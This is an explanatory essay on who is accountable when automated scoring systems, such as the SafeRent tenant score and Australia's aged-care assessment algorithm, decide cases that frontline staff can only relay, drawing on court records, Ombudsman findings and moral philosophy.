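# Accountability when an AI system decides and frontline staff only relay the decision

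## Decisions made by a system and delivered by staff

Many public services and companies let a computer system decide individual cases, such as who gets an apartment or how much home care a person receives, and have an employee deliver the result. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system, the vendor is the company that builds or supplies it, and the affected person is the one whose home, benefit, care, job or claim the decision concerns. Relaying staff are the frontline workers who pass the decision on and cannot change it. The system may be a model trained on data or a set of rules written by people, but this makes little difference to the staff. In both cases, the affected person can reach them but usually cannot reach the people who made the decision.

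The American tenant-screening case *Louis v. SafeRent* is a clear example. In the spring of 2021 Mary Louis, a Black woman in her fifties, applied for an apartment in Malden, Massachusetts. Her housing voucher, a public subsidy that the housing authority pays directly to the landlord, covered about 69% of her rent. On 27 May an employee of Metropolitan Management Group, which managed the building, emailed her that its outside screening service "has denied your tenancy". Her score was too low. She could contact the screening company with questions about the report.

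On the morning of 6 July, Louis wrote back and offered references from two landlords to show that she had paid her rent on time or early for sixteen years. Four minutes later, the employee replied, "We do not accept appeals and cannot override the outcome of the Tenant Screening," and invited her to apply again once she felt the outcome would be different. The emails appear in the *Amended Complaint* (2022) that Louis filed with another applicant, Monica Douglas, and a housing nonprofit. Louis took a different apartment that cost $200 a month more. She later told a reporter, "Everything is based on numbers," in a story carried by Fortune (2024).

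The SafeRent Score runs from 200 to 800. SafeRent Solutions, formerly CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions, computed it from credit records, bankruptcies, overdue accounts and evictions. The company called the tool "rules-based", but it also advertised that it chose and weighted the factors by how well they predicted lease performance, so the rules were based in large part on statistics. A landlord set a minimum score and received a decision to accept, decline or accept with conditions. The formula did not account for vouchers, which in Massachusetts, by the plaintiffs' figures, paid on average more than 73% of the holder's rent.

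The plaintiffs claimed disparate impact rather than intentional discrimination. Under disparate impact, a practice can be unlawful regardless of intent if it falls much harder on a protected group and lacks a sufficient justification. The SafeRent Score relied heavily on credit history, and in October 2021 the median credit score was 612 for Black consumers, 661 for Hispanic consumers and 725 for white consumers. The plaintiffs argued that credit history is a poor guide to whether a landlord will get the rent when a public agency pays most of it.

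Both companies asked the court to dismiss the case. Metropolitan's employee had told Louis that the company could not change the screening firm's decision, but the firm, SafeRent Solutions (2022), argued that it "does not make housing decisions; housing providers do". Metropolitan Management Group (2022) accepted that it used the score when deciding on applications and argued that the law let it reject people for bad credit. In restating the plaintiffs' account, it also described SafeRent's scoring method as "a black box".

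In *Memorandum and Order on Defendants' Motions to Dismiss* (2023), Judge Angel Kelley let the discrimination claims against both companies proceed. Kelley reasoned that if SafeRent alone controlled the calculation and landlords followed it, SafeRent could plausibly have controlled the decision too. Kelley did not find that SafeRent had controlled it, because a judge assumes the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true when deciding a motion to dismiss.

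No court found SafeRent liable. In the *Class Action Settlement Agreement and Release* (2024), the company denied any wrongdoing but agreed to pay up to $2.275 million, including $1.175 million for rejected applicants and the costs of running the settlement. It also agreed to change its product for at least five years. The plaintiffs' *Motion to Certify the Classes for Settlement Purposes* (2024) explains that a landlord who wants a score must now certify that the applicant has no housing voucher. Otherwise, SafeRent leaves out the score and any recommendation based on it, unless the National Fair Housing Alliance or a similar body has validated the score for voucher holders. Under the *Final Approval Order* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts is still supervising the settlement, and will do so for five years from the date SafeRent confirms the changes.

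Metropolitan's part of the case ended less visibly. The agreement covers only SafeRent, and Louis and Metropolitan reported to the court on their own talks in a separate *Joint Status Report* (2024). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary, *Louis v. SafeRent Solutions, LLC*, however, counts the claims against Metropolitan as settled too. In *Rental Applicants Using Housing Vouchers Settle Ground-Breaking Discrimination Class Action Against SafeRent* (2024), Greater Boston Legal Services expected landlords to look at a voucher holder's full record now that the score was gone. That may well happen, but the changes concern what the vendor sends, and each landlord still decides whether a leasing employee may reconsider a refusal.

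### The people behind the decision

Many people had each decided something before that email reached Louis. Public programmes have the same roles, but the rule writer often works in a ministry rather than at the vendor.

| Position | What they settle | In Louis's case |
|---|---|---|
| Legislator or executive | What the deployer may, must or must not take into account | Congress banned housing discrimination; federal guidance let owners reject applicants for poor credit |
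| Rule writer | How facts about a person become a result | SafeRent's modellers chose the factors and their weights |
| Vendor | What the product offers, shows and hides | SafeRent sold the score and kept the weights secret |
| Deployer | Whether to use the system, and for what | Metropolitan screened all its applicants with it |
| Manager | Cut-offs, exceptions, and what staff may see or change | Metropolitan had a minimum score and took no appeals |
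| Relaying staff | The wording and timing of the message | An employee answered in four minutes |
| Affected person | Nothing, though they can supply facts and object | Louis offered references |

SafeRent weighed the factors behind each score, and landlords set the pass mark with SafeRent's advice. According to the plaintiffs, landlords did so without knowing how the scores were produced. One property manager told Mary Louis's lawyers that the routine was to send off the applicant's details and wait "for a passing score". Louis was refused through this process, and neither company had anyone whose job was to consider her.

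An earlier Connecticut case against the same vendor involved a different product but a similar exchange with frontline staff. Carmen Arroyo wanted to move to a larger apartment with her son Mikhail, who had suffered a brain injury in an accident. The property manager, WinnResidential, screened him with CrimSAFE, which flags criminal records that match criteria the landlord has chosen. It flagged a pending shoplifting charge. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Connecticut (2023), the leasing staff did not tell Arroyo why her son had failed the screening, and they referred her to the vendor for the report. WinnResidential's rejection letter, which never arrived, named the vendor as the source of the report and said the vendor had not made the decision. WinnResidential told the state's human rights commission that it did not know the details behind each refusal because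 it trusted the vendor's reports. Mikhail moved in after more than a year.

In that case, the landlord chose to limit what its on-site staff knew. According to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit's *CFHC v. CoreLogic Rental Prop. Sols* (2026), WinnResidential's management could see the details of a criminal record, while the on-site manager learned only whether the applicant met the criteria. Each landlord decided which employees would see the full report, which was among the judges' reasons for holding that the vendor had not caused the refusal. The plaintiffs in Louis's case described the reverse, a vendor that gave landlords only the result and withheld the details. When an employee can't explain a refusal, it is hard for the applicant to tell whether the vendor or the landlord kept the details from the employee.

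### What staff may change

Discretion is the authority to choose between outcomes in an individual case. An override is the use of that authority to replace the system's result with a human decision. Some staff override the system when a case seems to call for it, others formally have the authority but rarely use it, and staff who only relay decisions do not have it.

When Metropolitan's employee in Malden wrote "cannot" to Louis, the obstacle was a company rule against appeals. The software would not have stopped Metropolitan from renting to her. Monica Douglas's case shows that a landlord could set a SafeRent Score aside. She had applied to a different company, Corcoran Management, which used the same score and also turned her down. She had an eviction on her record, because a landlord had wanted the unit for a relative, and more than 26 years of good history with another landlord. Her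 first appeal failed. The second, which a local housing group helped her write, succeeded, and according to the complaint she has paid on time since. Landlords could not, however, alter the formula. The plaintiffs' complaint in places fails to distinguish setting a score aside from altering the formula, which helped SafeRent argue that landlords were in charge all along.

Official policy sometimes bars staff from changing a system's decision. In *How computers decide who gets care* (Open Forum), Laura Davy writes that assessors using Australia's home-care assessment tool may not change its result except in a few preset circumstances.

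Formal authority to overrule a system often makes no difference in practice. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (Dedyaev, 2026) summarises Ben Green's 2022 review of 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms. The oversight often gave no meaningful control, and the human reviewer could lend legitimacy to the output instead of correcting it. Corcoran told Douglas that its leasing manager did not receive the detailed credit information when running the screening. A manager in that position who wanted to overrule a "deny" would have had no evidence to set against it, and would have had to explain herself if the tenant later stopped paying. If she lets the result stand every time, the applicant is no better off than if the company had forbidden her to change it.

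### Accountability and responsibility

Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) gives a widely used definition of accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum might be a court, a parliament, an ombudsman or a superior.

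Very little of this was available to Louis in July 2021. The employee could not explain the score because SafeRent did not disclose the weights. Nobody had to answer Louis's questions, and without an appeals process, nobody could judge whether the refusal was right. The screening company's contact details were for people who thought the report contained a mistake, but Louis had a different objection. She agreed that her record was less than ideal but thought it counted for too much compared with sixteen years of paid rent.

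She got a forum when she sued, a year after the refusal, but it was incomplete by Bovens's definition. SafeRent had to argue its position in public and ended up paying, so it gave some explanation and faced consequences. The court never judged its conduct because the company settled first.

Responsibility is a looser word than accountability, and people who argue about these cases often mean different things by it. Someone is causally responsible for a refusal if their actions helped cause it. Their role responsibilities are whatever their job obliges them to look after. Someone is morally responsible if they deserve blame or credit for what happened, which normally requires some knowledge and some control. A person or company is legally responsible if the law can make them pay, put things right or accept a penalty.

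Causal, role, legal and moral responsibility can fall on different people. The employee who wrote to Louis was at most a small part of the cause, since a colleague would presumably have sent the same refusal. Answering applicants was part of the employee's role. The plaintiffs sued two companies and no employee, so the employee's legal responsibility was not at issue. Moral responsibility is harder to assign, and a worker in that position may be blamed anyway, simply for being the nearest person, a pattern called the moral crumple zone.

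### How discretion left the front line

The idea that frontline workers have valuable discretion to lose comes mainly from the American political scientist Michael Lipsky. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), he studied teachers, police officers, welfare workers and others who deal with the public in person, and argued that their everyday choices add up to the policy people actually get. Davy, in Open Forum, restates why Lipsky thought these choices were unavoidable, which is that rules are always incomplete, resources are short and every client is different. But Lipsky also described overworked officials who rationed their attention and fell back on stereotypes.

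*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002), by Bovens and his colleague Stavros Zouridis, traces the shift from official to software in three stages, with examples from the Dutch agencies that handled student grants and traffic fines. In a street-level bureaucracy, an official decides the case. In a screen-level bureaucracy, the official types answers into fixed fields and the software steers the outcome. In a system-level bureaucracy, the software handles ordinary cases from start to finish, and the remaining discretion belongs to the people who design the system and turn the statute into code. The staff who still talk to the public work on help desks and information lines, where they effectively relay the system's decisions.

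Dedyaev concludes from this that frontline officials could soften a rule for someone it did not fit, but once the rule is in the software, the only way to soften it is to redesign the system. SafeRent's marketing promised to "automate human judgement", which had included the option of ringing an applicant's previous landlord.

There is a case for not letting staff make exceptions. The property manager who waited for a passing score also told the lawyers that not knowing why applicants failed kept the process fair and protected their privacy. A leasing agent who can make exceptions can make them for people she likes, and a rejected applicant will seldom be able to prove it. A formula at least treats two people with the same record alike, but somebody chooses what goes into the record. Somebody at SafeRent also used discretion in deciding to count debts unrelated to renting and leave out the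 voucher, and that one decision applied to everyone. The plaintiffs estimated that in one year more than 1,500 Black and more than 1,900 Hispanic voucher holders in Massachusetts looked for an apartment and went through screening of some kind.

Corrections spread in the same way. One settlement changed what SafeRent reports about voucher holders as a group, which leasing agents could not have done, however sympathetic they were. But the settlement came in 2024, three years after Louis needed an apartment.

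## Australia's home care assessments, where assessors may not change the result

Legislation stops Australia's home care assessors from changing an algorithm's result, whereas Metropolitan Management Group could have dropped its own rule against appeals and let an employee reconsider Mary Louis's application. An assessor interviews an older person who wants government-funded help at home and enters the answers in the Integrated Assessment Tool, a digital questionnaire. One algorithm then sets the person's funding, and another sets how urgently they should get it. The assessor must pass on both results, even if they think either is wrong.

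The restriction took effect on 1 November 2025, together with a new Aged Care Act and a new home care programme called Support at Home. The federal Department of Health, Disability and Ageing deploys the system and pays outside organisations to carry out the assessments. In December 2024 it awarded them five-year contracts worth 1.5 billion Australian dollars, according to the Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system*. The Weekly Times' *Minister defends algorithm as watchdog finds unfair outcomes* (2026) reported that Sam Rae, the Aged Care Minister, expected about half a million assessments in the year.

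### From the interview to a funding level

The assessor visits or phones the older person and works through questions about their physical, cognitive and social needs. Clinical assessors can do comprehensive assessments, while non-clinical assessors handle the simpler home support assessments. Assessors use an online portal, an app or a paper form that they type up afterwards, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Assessor Portal User Guide 6* (2026). A complex case can take up to three hours. Officials told a Senate hearing in April 2026 that assessors did about 24% of assessments by phone, The Medical Republic reported in *What are human assessors good for*.

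When a person's situation requires it, the assessor also uses one or more of 11 validated instruments, which are standard tests and questionnaires that researchers have checked against the condition they are meant to measure. The instruments in the tool's 2023 trial included the de Morton Mobility Index for movement, the Geriatric Depression Scale, and the Kimberley Indigenous Cognitive Assessment, a test of memory and thinking for Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people.

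Assessors can also type notes into free-text fields. These notes help them write the person's support plan later, but the algorithm does not use them, so a circumstance that fits none of the fixed fields has no effect on the funding.

The classification algorithm works in three layers, according to internal papers that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing released under freedom of information law. It starts with functional ability, meaning what the person can and cannot do. It then accounts for how well the person's needs are already met. A man who cannot shower alone but whose daughter helps him every morning has fewer unmet needs than a man with the same disability and no one to help. Finally, it adjusts for "compounding factors", which make a case more complex than others with similar abilities and help.

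The audit office calls the algorithm rules-based, and the Aged Care Rules 2025 set out the criteria for ability and for met needs. But they omit the regression equations for the compounding factors, as an official pointed out in an October 2025 email. These equations give each factor a weight estimated from data. The Australian algorithm therefore combines written rules and statistics, as the SafeRent Score did. The same algorithm is used for everyone until the department revises it.

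The algorithm can find a person ineligible for ongoing support, place them in the basic Commonwealth Home Support Programme, or assign one of eight Support at Home levels. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Support at Home program* (2026) gives these budgets from 1 July 2026, here rounded to the dollar:

| Level | Budget per quarter (Australian dollars) | Budget per year (Australian dollars) |
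|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,753 | 11,010 |
| 2 | 4,113 | 16,451 |
| 3 | 5,634 | 22,537 |
| 4 | 7,617 | 30,469 |
| 5 | 10,182 | 40,730 |
| 6 | 12,341 | 49,365 |
| 7 | 14,915 | 59,660 |
| 8 | 20,034 | 80,137 |

Being placed one level too low costs a person at least $5,400 a year, and about $20,500 if they are placed at level 7 instead of level 8. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Funding for Support at Home* states that care management takes 10% of each budget before the person buys any services. It also announced a further rise in subsidy rates for 1 October 2026 to cover higher pay for nurses.

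A separate algorithm rates the person's priority as urgent, high, medium or standard. It uses information from the same interview, including the person's care needs and living arrangements, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Support at Home* (2025). Priority matters because people do not receive funding as soon as they are approved. On 30 June 2026, more than 390,000 people had ongoing packages and over 106,000 were still waiting for their approved level of help. Based on figures from earlier in the year, more than 6,400 people had died while waiting, according to Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*, a summary of an ABC news story.

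Social Mag's *Aide à domicile* recounts a complaint from the Ombudsman's later report, in which a family said their mother, who had a progressive neurological disease and considerable needs, faced a wait of ten to eleven months. For someone in her condition, even the right level of funding is of little use after such a long wait.

### How assessors lost the override

Developers began prototyping the tool in 2020. In 2022 Flinders University oversaw a small trial in which assessors practised on actors playing older people and could override the result. A national trial followed in April 2023. Over three months, assessors completed 22,002 assessments with real clients, and the department used the data to build the classification system.

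The department hired the consultancy Taylor Fry to review the trial data. The firm examined whether the data were complete, reliable and free of bias, but did not review the model the department was building from them. Its opinion mainly concerned a system that would "operate alongside funding assessments rather than determine funding directly". It thought it prudent to run such a system for a while before any funding depended on it. The firm said it was "out of scope for us to examine" whether the system would perform well enough to remove the human decision-maker.

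Taylor Fry also found that some of the data was sparse. Fewer than 3% of participants completed the incontinence scales or the depression scale, probably because most did not meet the criteria for them. Few took the cognition tests in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded assessors of the tests' importance. The firm urged the department to validate the data further rather than rely on the firm's opinion alone.

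Officials later told senators that the government had decided in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget to remove the override. When asked who had made the decision, Greg Pugh, who runs the department's home support division, said only that it was "made by government". Assessors seem to have learned of it much later. Liao's *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* reports that the department promised them an override in early guidance, and The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong* places the change some time between May and November 2025.

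The department published the new assessment manual on 31 October 2025, the day before it took effect. The manual let assessors override the result only to recommend residential care or a short-term programme, such as restorative or end-of-life care. For ongoing home support, they had to accept the level in the result. The department's example of a forbidden change was moving someone from level 3 to level 4, a difference now worth almost $8,000 a year.

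Managers telephoned the assessment organisations that day with prepared talking points. They were to ask how staff were feeling, acknowledge the pressure on them, and explain that the change was based on "clear legal guidance". One question in the accompanying questions and answers was how anyone could know that the algorithm would be correct, given that "we are removing the assessors ability to exercise clinical judgement". The suggested answer was to cite the 22,000 trial assessments and the skill of assessors in filling in the form.

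That answer claimed more for the trial than Taylor Fry had been willing to. A large set of assessments can help build a formula, but it can't establish that the formula is good enough to stop assessors from changing its results. If asked whether assessors could at least override the result for First Nations people, managers were to say no and suggest the culturally appropriate instruments within the tool.

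The override button stayed in the software because assessors still needed it for short-term and residential care. Anyone who used it had to enter a reason. From 1 November, the department planned to monitor its use regularly and raise improper overrides with the assessment organisations as part of managing their contracts. It promised a "supportive and educational approach" at first, but an organisation that depends on a government contract has good reason to make sure its staff don't use the button.

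### What the assessor still decides

Under the Aged Care Act, a human official called an assessment delegate approves a person's access to services and decides their funding level. But the delegate must follow the criteria in the Aged Care Rules, and the department reads those as allowing no ongoing level other than the algorithm's.

David Pocock, an independent senator, asked officials at the April hearing what the point of such a decision-maker was. Julia Atkinson, an assistant secretary at the department, called the delegate "a point of check and balance within the assessment", someone who confirms that the assessor has completed the tool properly. She said the algorithm's outcome "is not the decision taken by the assessor". In her account, the assessor decides to run the algorithm and vouches that the answers describe the person accurately.

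Assessors do more than the employee who emailed Mary Louis. They judge how well someone walks, choose whether to test for dementia, and write the support plan once the funding level is known. They have discretion over the answers and the plan, but they only relay the funding level.

An assessor who thinks the level is too low can check the answers for mistakes, and a delegate has 42 days from the decision to request a correction. If every answer is accurate, the only way to get a different level is to enter a false one. Officials could not tell the senators how often delegates had challenged an outcome, so the department had no ready measure of how often its trained staff disagreed with the algorithm.

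### The department's defence, and the charge that it blamed assessors

Pugh mainly argued that the old system treated people unequally. He said assessors had so much discretion that people with similar clinical needs got very different outcomes depending on where they lived and who assessed them. In 2024–25 assessors approved 20 to 25% of home care packages at the highest of the four old levels, but up to 60% in some jurisdictions. He also pointed to $4 billion in unspent funds as a sign that some people had received more than they needed.

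These figures do suggest a problem. Differences in age and health between places are unlikely to explain a gap of that size on their own. The unspent money is weaker evidence, because people may also leave money unspent when they can't find a provider with available staff. The department added that funding is limited and that standardising the assessments shares it out more fairly. That is a reasonable concern when 106,000 people are waiting, because a generous assessor in one town makes people elsewhere wait longer.

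An algorithm can treat people consistently and still be wrong about everyone with a particular condition. This appears to have happened with motor neurone disease, which can disable a person within months. Liao writes that the tool repeatedly failed to detect the urgency of these cases. On 3 June 2026, the government announced a separate priority pathway for people with the disease.

Rae also defended the reform as faster, putting the median wait for an assessment at under a month, against as long as ten months under the old system. He was comparing a typical wait now with an extreme one before. The audit office reported an average wait of 53.5 days outside hospitals in October 2025, just before the change. Waits seem to have shortened, but it isn't clear that banning overrides contributed much, since assessors would need to override a result only in disputed cases.

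When complaints reached the national press, the department stressed the assessors' role. A spokesperson said the algorithm "does not replace assessor input and relies on assessors documenting their advice" in the tool first. Pugh later told the senators that the tool "is only as strong as the information entered into it". The Medical Republic took the spokesperson's statement to mean that any wrong result was the assessor's fault. It asked the department whether it meant this, but received no reply by its deadline.

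The department never explicitly blamed assessors, but its statement left little room for any other explanation because the department named no way the algorithm itself might be wrong. Monique Ryan, an independent member of parliament, said the statement "misses the point", because an assessor can enter everything correctly and the output "can be entirely wrong". If Ryan is right, better training for assessors will not fix the problem.

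The algorithm's design gives some reason to take Ryan's objection seriously. According to Hindustan Times' *Australia's aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone's listening*, the best way to build such a tool is to assess many people, see what care they then receive, and check whether it serves them well. No public evidence shows that the developers did so. Experts instead estimated how much support a person who gave certain answers would need. Each of the 11 instruments also has an error rate, and the errors compound when the algorithm combines the instruments. Lynda Henderson, who helped design the tool, said she felt "fury" that it had become a prescriptive algorithm.

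### Complaints and requests for review

An older person who disagrees with the level has 28 days to ask the department for a review. By April 2026 the department had registered about 800 requests. It had finished 181 of them and reached a different decision in 24, or about 13%.

Liao gives a later figure of 989 requests since November 2025, compared with 170 in all of 2024–25. By early June the department had finalised 606. It upheld the original decision in 92 cases and varied or set it aside in 132. People withdrew 215 requests, and the department found that 102 had no legal standing. These outcomes add up to 541, which leaves 65 of the finalised requests unexplained.

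The original decision was overturned in 132 of the 224 cases that ended in a ruling, or 59%. This high rate is weak evidence about assessments in general, because people who expect to win are more likely to apply. There were 989 requests in about seven months, which is well under 1% of assessments at a rate of half a million a year. The low number doesn't prove that people were satisfied, because they often did not know the reasoning behind their score, and many were ill or frail when the letter came.

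Other bodies also received complaints. Families, assessors and advocacy groups had made hundreds by mid-April, according to HelloCare's *Ombudsman investigating complaints about aged care tool* (2026). Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool* reported that Ageing Australia, which represents care providers, said it had more than 150 examples of incorrect outcomes. Providers see clients every week and can tell when a budget falls short, but they also earn more when levels are higher. The Inspector-General of Aged Care, the sector's official watchdog, has no such interest. Its *Submission to the Support at Home program Senate inquiry* (2026), made in July, listed flaws in the tool among several settings that were "all too often accelerating decline".

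### The Ombudsman's findings

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, opened an inquiry in April 2026. It was initially meant to cover the complaints, not the algorithm. In *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026), the Australian Human Rights Commission called human oversight essential to protecting older people. Anderson published his report on 26 October and concluded that the department had administered the system unreasonably.

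Much of the criticism concerned preparation. The department had introduced the tool without a meaningful risk assessment. It had also given the impression that its trials and consultations covered the current system, when they had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. In a passage quoted in Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions*, Anderson wrote that the department had failed to understand important parts of its own legal framework and might still not understand them.

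He also called the tool a "technological black box", because the public could not find out how answers turned into results. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports that the department had failed to comply with two recommendations from the royal commission into Robodebt, an earlier automated scheme that miscalculated welfare debts. One was for agencies to offer a way to seek review, explain automated decisions in plain language and publish the business rules and algorithms behind them. The other was for a body to monitor and audit such decisions.

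The department had no technical reason to keep the classification algorithm secret. In October 2025 a departmental official emailed colleagues that outside experts could scrutinise it because it "is not a black box model". The department did not publish information about the algorithm until 6 October 2026, less than three weeks before the Ombudsman's report. Anderson welcomed the release but said it was not yet clear whether experts could use it to reproduce people's results.

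The ombudsman's findings on the contractors weaken the department's defence the most. The department had told everyone that good results depended on skilled assessors, and it was monitoring whether they used the override button. But UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*, which summarises a Guardian story, reports that the department had not made sure that assessment organisations met the quality controls in their contracts, or checked that all assessors held the required clinical qualifications.

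Anderson did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or estimate how often they were wrong. He described many outcomes as inappropriate, but he was investigating complaints, so his inquiry does not show how common such outcomes are among the half a million people assessed each year. His finding that a reasonable person would lack confidence in the system is about how the department built, explained and supervised it, and would stand even if most of the results were right.

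His main proposal was to change the law so that assessment delegates could substitute their own decision when a result was clinically inappropriate or against the older person's best interests. The government accepted six of his ten recommendations, but the department only "noted" this one. Rae said the department had accepted the rest "at least in principle".

### The Senate's bill and the route due in January 2027

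By then Parliament had been arguing about the override for months. *Human oversight not part of IAT review* (Egan, 2026) reports that the Health Minister, Mark Butler, announced a three-month review of the tool in early June, and that the review excluded human oversight. Anne Ruston, the opposition's aged care spokesperson, introduced a bill to restore the override, which the Greens and Pocock co-sponsored. The bill would let qualified assessors change a result if they believed the tool had underestimated a person's needs or priority. Decision notices would have to explain how the tool was used, and anyone assessed since 1 November 2025 could ask for a reassessment.

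Egan (2026), in *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*, reported that the Senate passed the bill around the start of July, with the governing Labor Party voting against it. The bill had evidently not become law by late October, when the Ombudsman found that assessors still had no authority to replace a result. Rae instead promised his own mechanism, and Parliament legislated for it in October.

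Rae's escalation pathway is due to start on 11 January 2027. An assessor who believes that the tool cannot properly assess someone's complex condition will be able to tell the department. If a delegate there agrees, the person will get what Rae called "an alternate clinically informed approach". The government says the pathway is for exceptional circumstances.

Rae himself said that escalation and override were "importantly different". Under the Senate's bill, the assessor who met the person could change the result. Under the pathway, she can only ask the department to change it, and she has to argue that the tool is unsuitable for the case, which is harder to show than that the result was one level too low. Someone with ordinary ailments who was placed at level 3 but should have been at level 4 may well not qualify. The pathway does at least give assessors someone to report problems to,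 and it leaves exceptions to the department, which can compare them across the country.

Anderson doubted that the pathway would be enough. The Older Persons Advocacy Network, which helps people with complaints about their care, called the pathway "a sensible approach" but wanted independent advocates involved and clearer rules on how to appeal. It also wanted the process to allow for people whose condition changes after the interview.

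In November the Senate committee examining Support at Home published an interim report with 19 recommendations, one of which was to change the law immediately so that clinicians can override both algorithms during an assessment. According to Head Topics, the senators argued that the algorithms frequently underestimate what people need. This goes further than the Ombudsman, who had not measured whether they do. The government has commissioned an independent review of the classification and priority algorithms, to be published in the first half of 2027. Labor's senators are withholding comment until the committee's final report, now due in November 2027, when the new pathway should have been running for about ten months.

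## Whether staff who only relay a decision are responsible for it

An Australian assessor who tells an older woman that she will get level 3 home care did not choose that level and is not allowed to change it. Blaming the assessor for the level seems unfair, and moral philosophy has a standard explanation of why. According to *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (Rudy-Hiller 2022), philosophers usually hold that someone can be praised or blamed for an action if, and only if, they had enough control over it and the relevant knowledge. On one common account, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, having control means that the person could have done something else.

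Applied to relaying staff, the argument runs as follows:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it and knew, or should have known, what they were bringing about.
2. Relaying staff have no control over the system's result.
3. They do not know how the system reached the result or whether it is right.
4. So they are not responsible for the result.

Staff are not responsible for a decision they relay if either they did not know it was wrong or they could not prevent it. A critic who proves that a clerk knew a refusal was wrong has therefore not yet proved that she is responsible for it, because she may still have been powerless to prevent it. But this argument covers only the system's result. Staff may well be responsible for how they type in answers, what words they choose, and whether they speak up.

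### Control, knowledge and instructions

Some philosophers reject the first premise as it stands. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, argues that a person can be responsible without having control when the harm occurs. A driver with epilepsy has a seizure and injures a cyclist. She cannot steer during the seizure, but the chapter counts her as responsible for the injury because she chose to drive knowing she might have a seizure.

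A clerk who takes a job relaying decisions, knowing that the system makes mistakes, is a little like this driver. But the cyclist would have been safe if the driver had stayed at home, whereas the system will keep refusing people whether or not the clerk takes the job. Australia's assessors did not even choose the arrangement, since the government took away their power to override the system after they had started the job. An official who removes that power, or a company that buys a system and forbids its staff to depart from the results, is more like the driver.

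The second premise seems to overlook that staff control their own participation. Nobody forced Metropolitan's employee to email Mary Louis. But if the employee had refused, Louis would still have been denied the apartment because her score was below the landlord's minimum, and she would have found out later. Control over the message matters because a late or confusing notice can make someone miss the deadline for a review, but it doesn't let staff change the decision.

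In some jobs, a decision can't take effect until a worker runs the program or signs the result. These workers can delay the decision, but they can't replace it with a better one. For example, an older woman whose assessor won't finish the paperwork gets no help.

Control over the inputs is a more serious problem for the argument. If an assessor carelessly records that a man can shower alone, and his funding comes out too low as a result, she is responsible for the mistake and at least partly for the funding level, because she helped cause it and could have prevented it. If her answers were accurate and the level is still wrong, she could have changed it only by lying.

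The third premise is often false. A clerk doesn't need to understand a formula to see that it has used the wrong facts, or that its result makes no sense for the person at the counter. Ignorance is also not always an excuse. As the handbook chapter points out, a driver who runs a red light can't defend herself by saying she didn't know the rule, because drivers have a duty to know it. A leasing agent who sends thirty refusals a week and sees that nearly all go to people with vouchers should at some point ask why.

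Staff may also say they were following their employer's instructions, but this excuse is weaker than it looks. According to the handbook chapter, if a scientist releases a poison on orders, the person who gave the order is morally responsible, but that does not clear the scientist. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare contrast two views of obedience. The political theorist Hannah Arendt worried that official language detaches people from what they do, until obeying authority takes the place of conscience. The philosopher Arthur Applbaum denies that Sanson, the executioner of Paris, is an example of this. Sanson saw himself as a professional, bound by the norms of his role rather than by an authority's commands.

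Nurses and clinical assessors have professional norms too, which can give them grounds to object to an instruction. A leasing agent usually has only the employer's rules and ordinary morality. But an executioner who follows his profession's norms can still wrong the person he executes, and a nurse who follows her profession's code can still do something she should have refused to do.

A worker who refuses to relay a decision may lose her job and leave the affected person no better off. People seem to feel less responsible when they have less choice. In a simulated drone-monitoring task in *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), participants who could select only one action felt less responsible for a crash than those who could select several. They rejected that one action in only 22 of 700 decisions, but it was nearly always the right one, so they seldom had a good reason to reject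 it.

Many staff who only relay a decision are not responsible for the result, as long as they entered the facts correctly. They are still responsible for what they do with the control and knowledge they have.

### What staff still owe the affected person

Some philosophers think people can owe an explanation even for harm that was not their fault. Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* that a person is answerable for a harm if they caused it and were obliged to guard against harm of that kind. In an example he borrows from the philosopher Bernard Williams, a careful lorry driver runs over a child through bad luck. The driver does not deserve blame, but it would be callous of him to say that the death had nothing to do with him. The child's parents can ask him to account for his part, and he has to reply, even if he can only say that he did his best.

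Kiener thinks small contributions count, so the engineers, testers and users of a self-driving car could all be answerable for the same crash. By his test, a home care assessor is probably answerable for a wrong funding level, because her answers helped produce it and her job is to establish what the person needs. A call-centre agent who reads out a finished result probably is not, because she contributed nothing to it. Kiener acknowledges that his view is unusual. Other philosophers who write about answerability say that people are answerable only for what reflects their own judgement, which would excuse the lorry driver and, if her answers were accurate, the assessor.

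*Owning Decisions* (Zeiser, 2024) is about whose judgement a decision reflects. Zeiser separates who is to blame for a decision, who can justify it and whose decision it was. He imagines Susan, a recruiter who follows a hiring tool's recommendations without knowing how it weighs experience against other skills. If she had read the applications herself, the choice would have reflected what she values in a candidate. With the tool, the decision is less her own, but she can at least disagree with the recommendation. A worker who only relays a result contributes no judgement about what the outcome should be. The SafeRent Score, for example, reflected SafeRent's view of a good tenant, whatever the leasing agent thought.

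A worker should therefore be honest about who made the decision. She should not present it as her own, invent reasons for it, or blame the computer if her employer could have acted differently. Metropolitan's employee may have believed the "cannot" in the email to Louis, but it would have been more accurate to write that the company had decided not to reconsider refusals. Louis would then have known whom to argue with.

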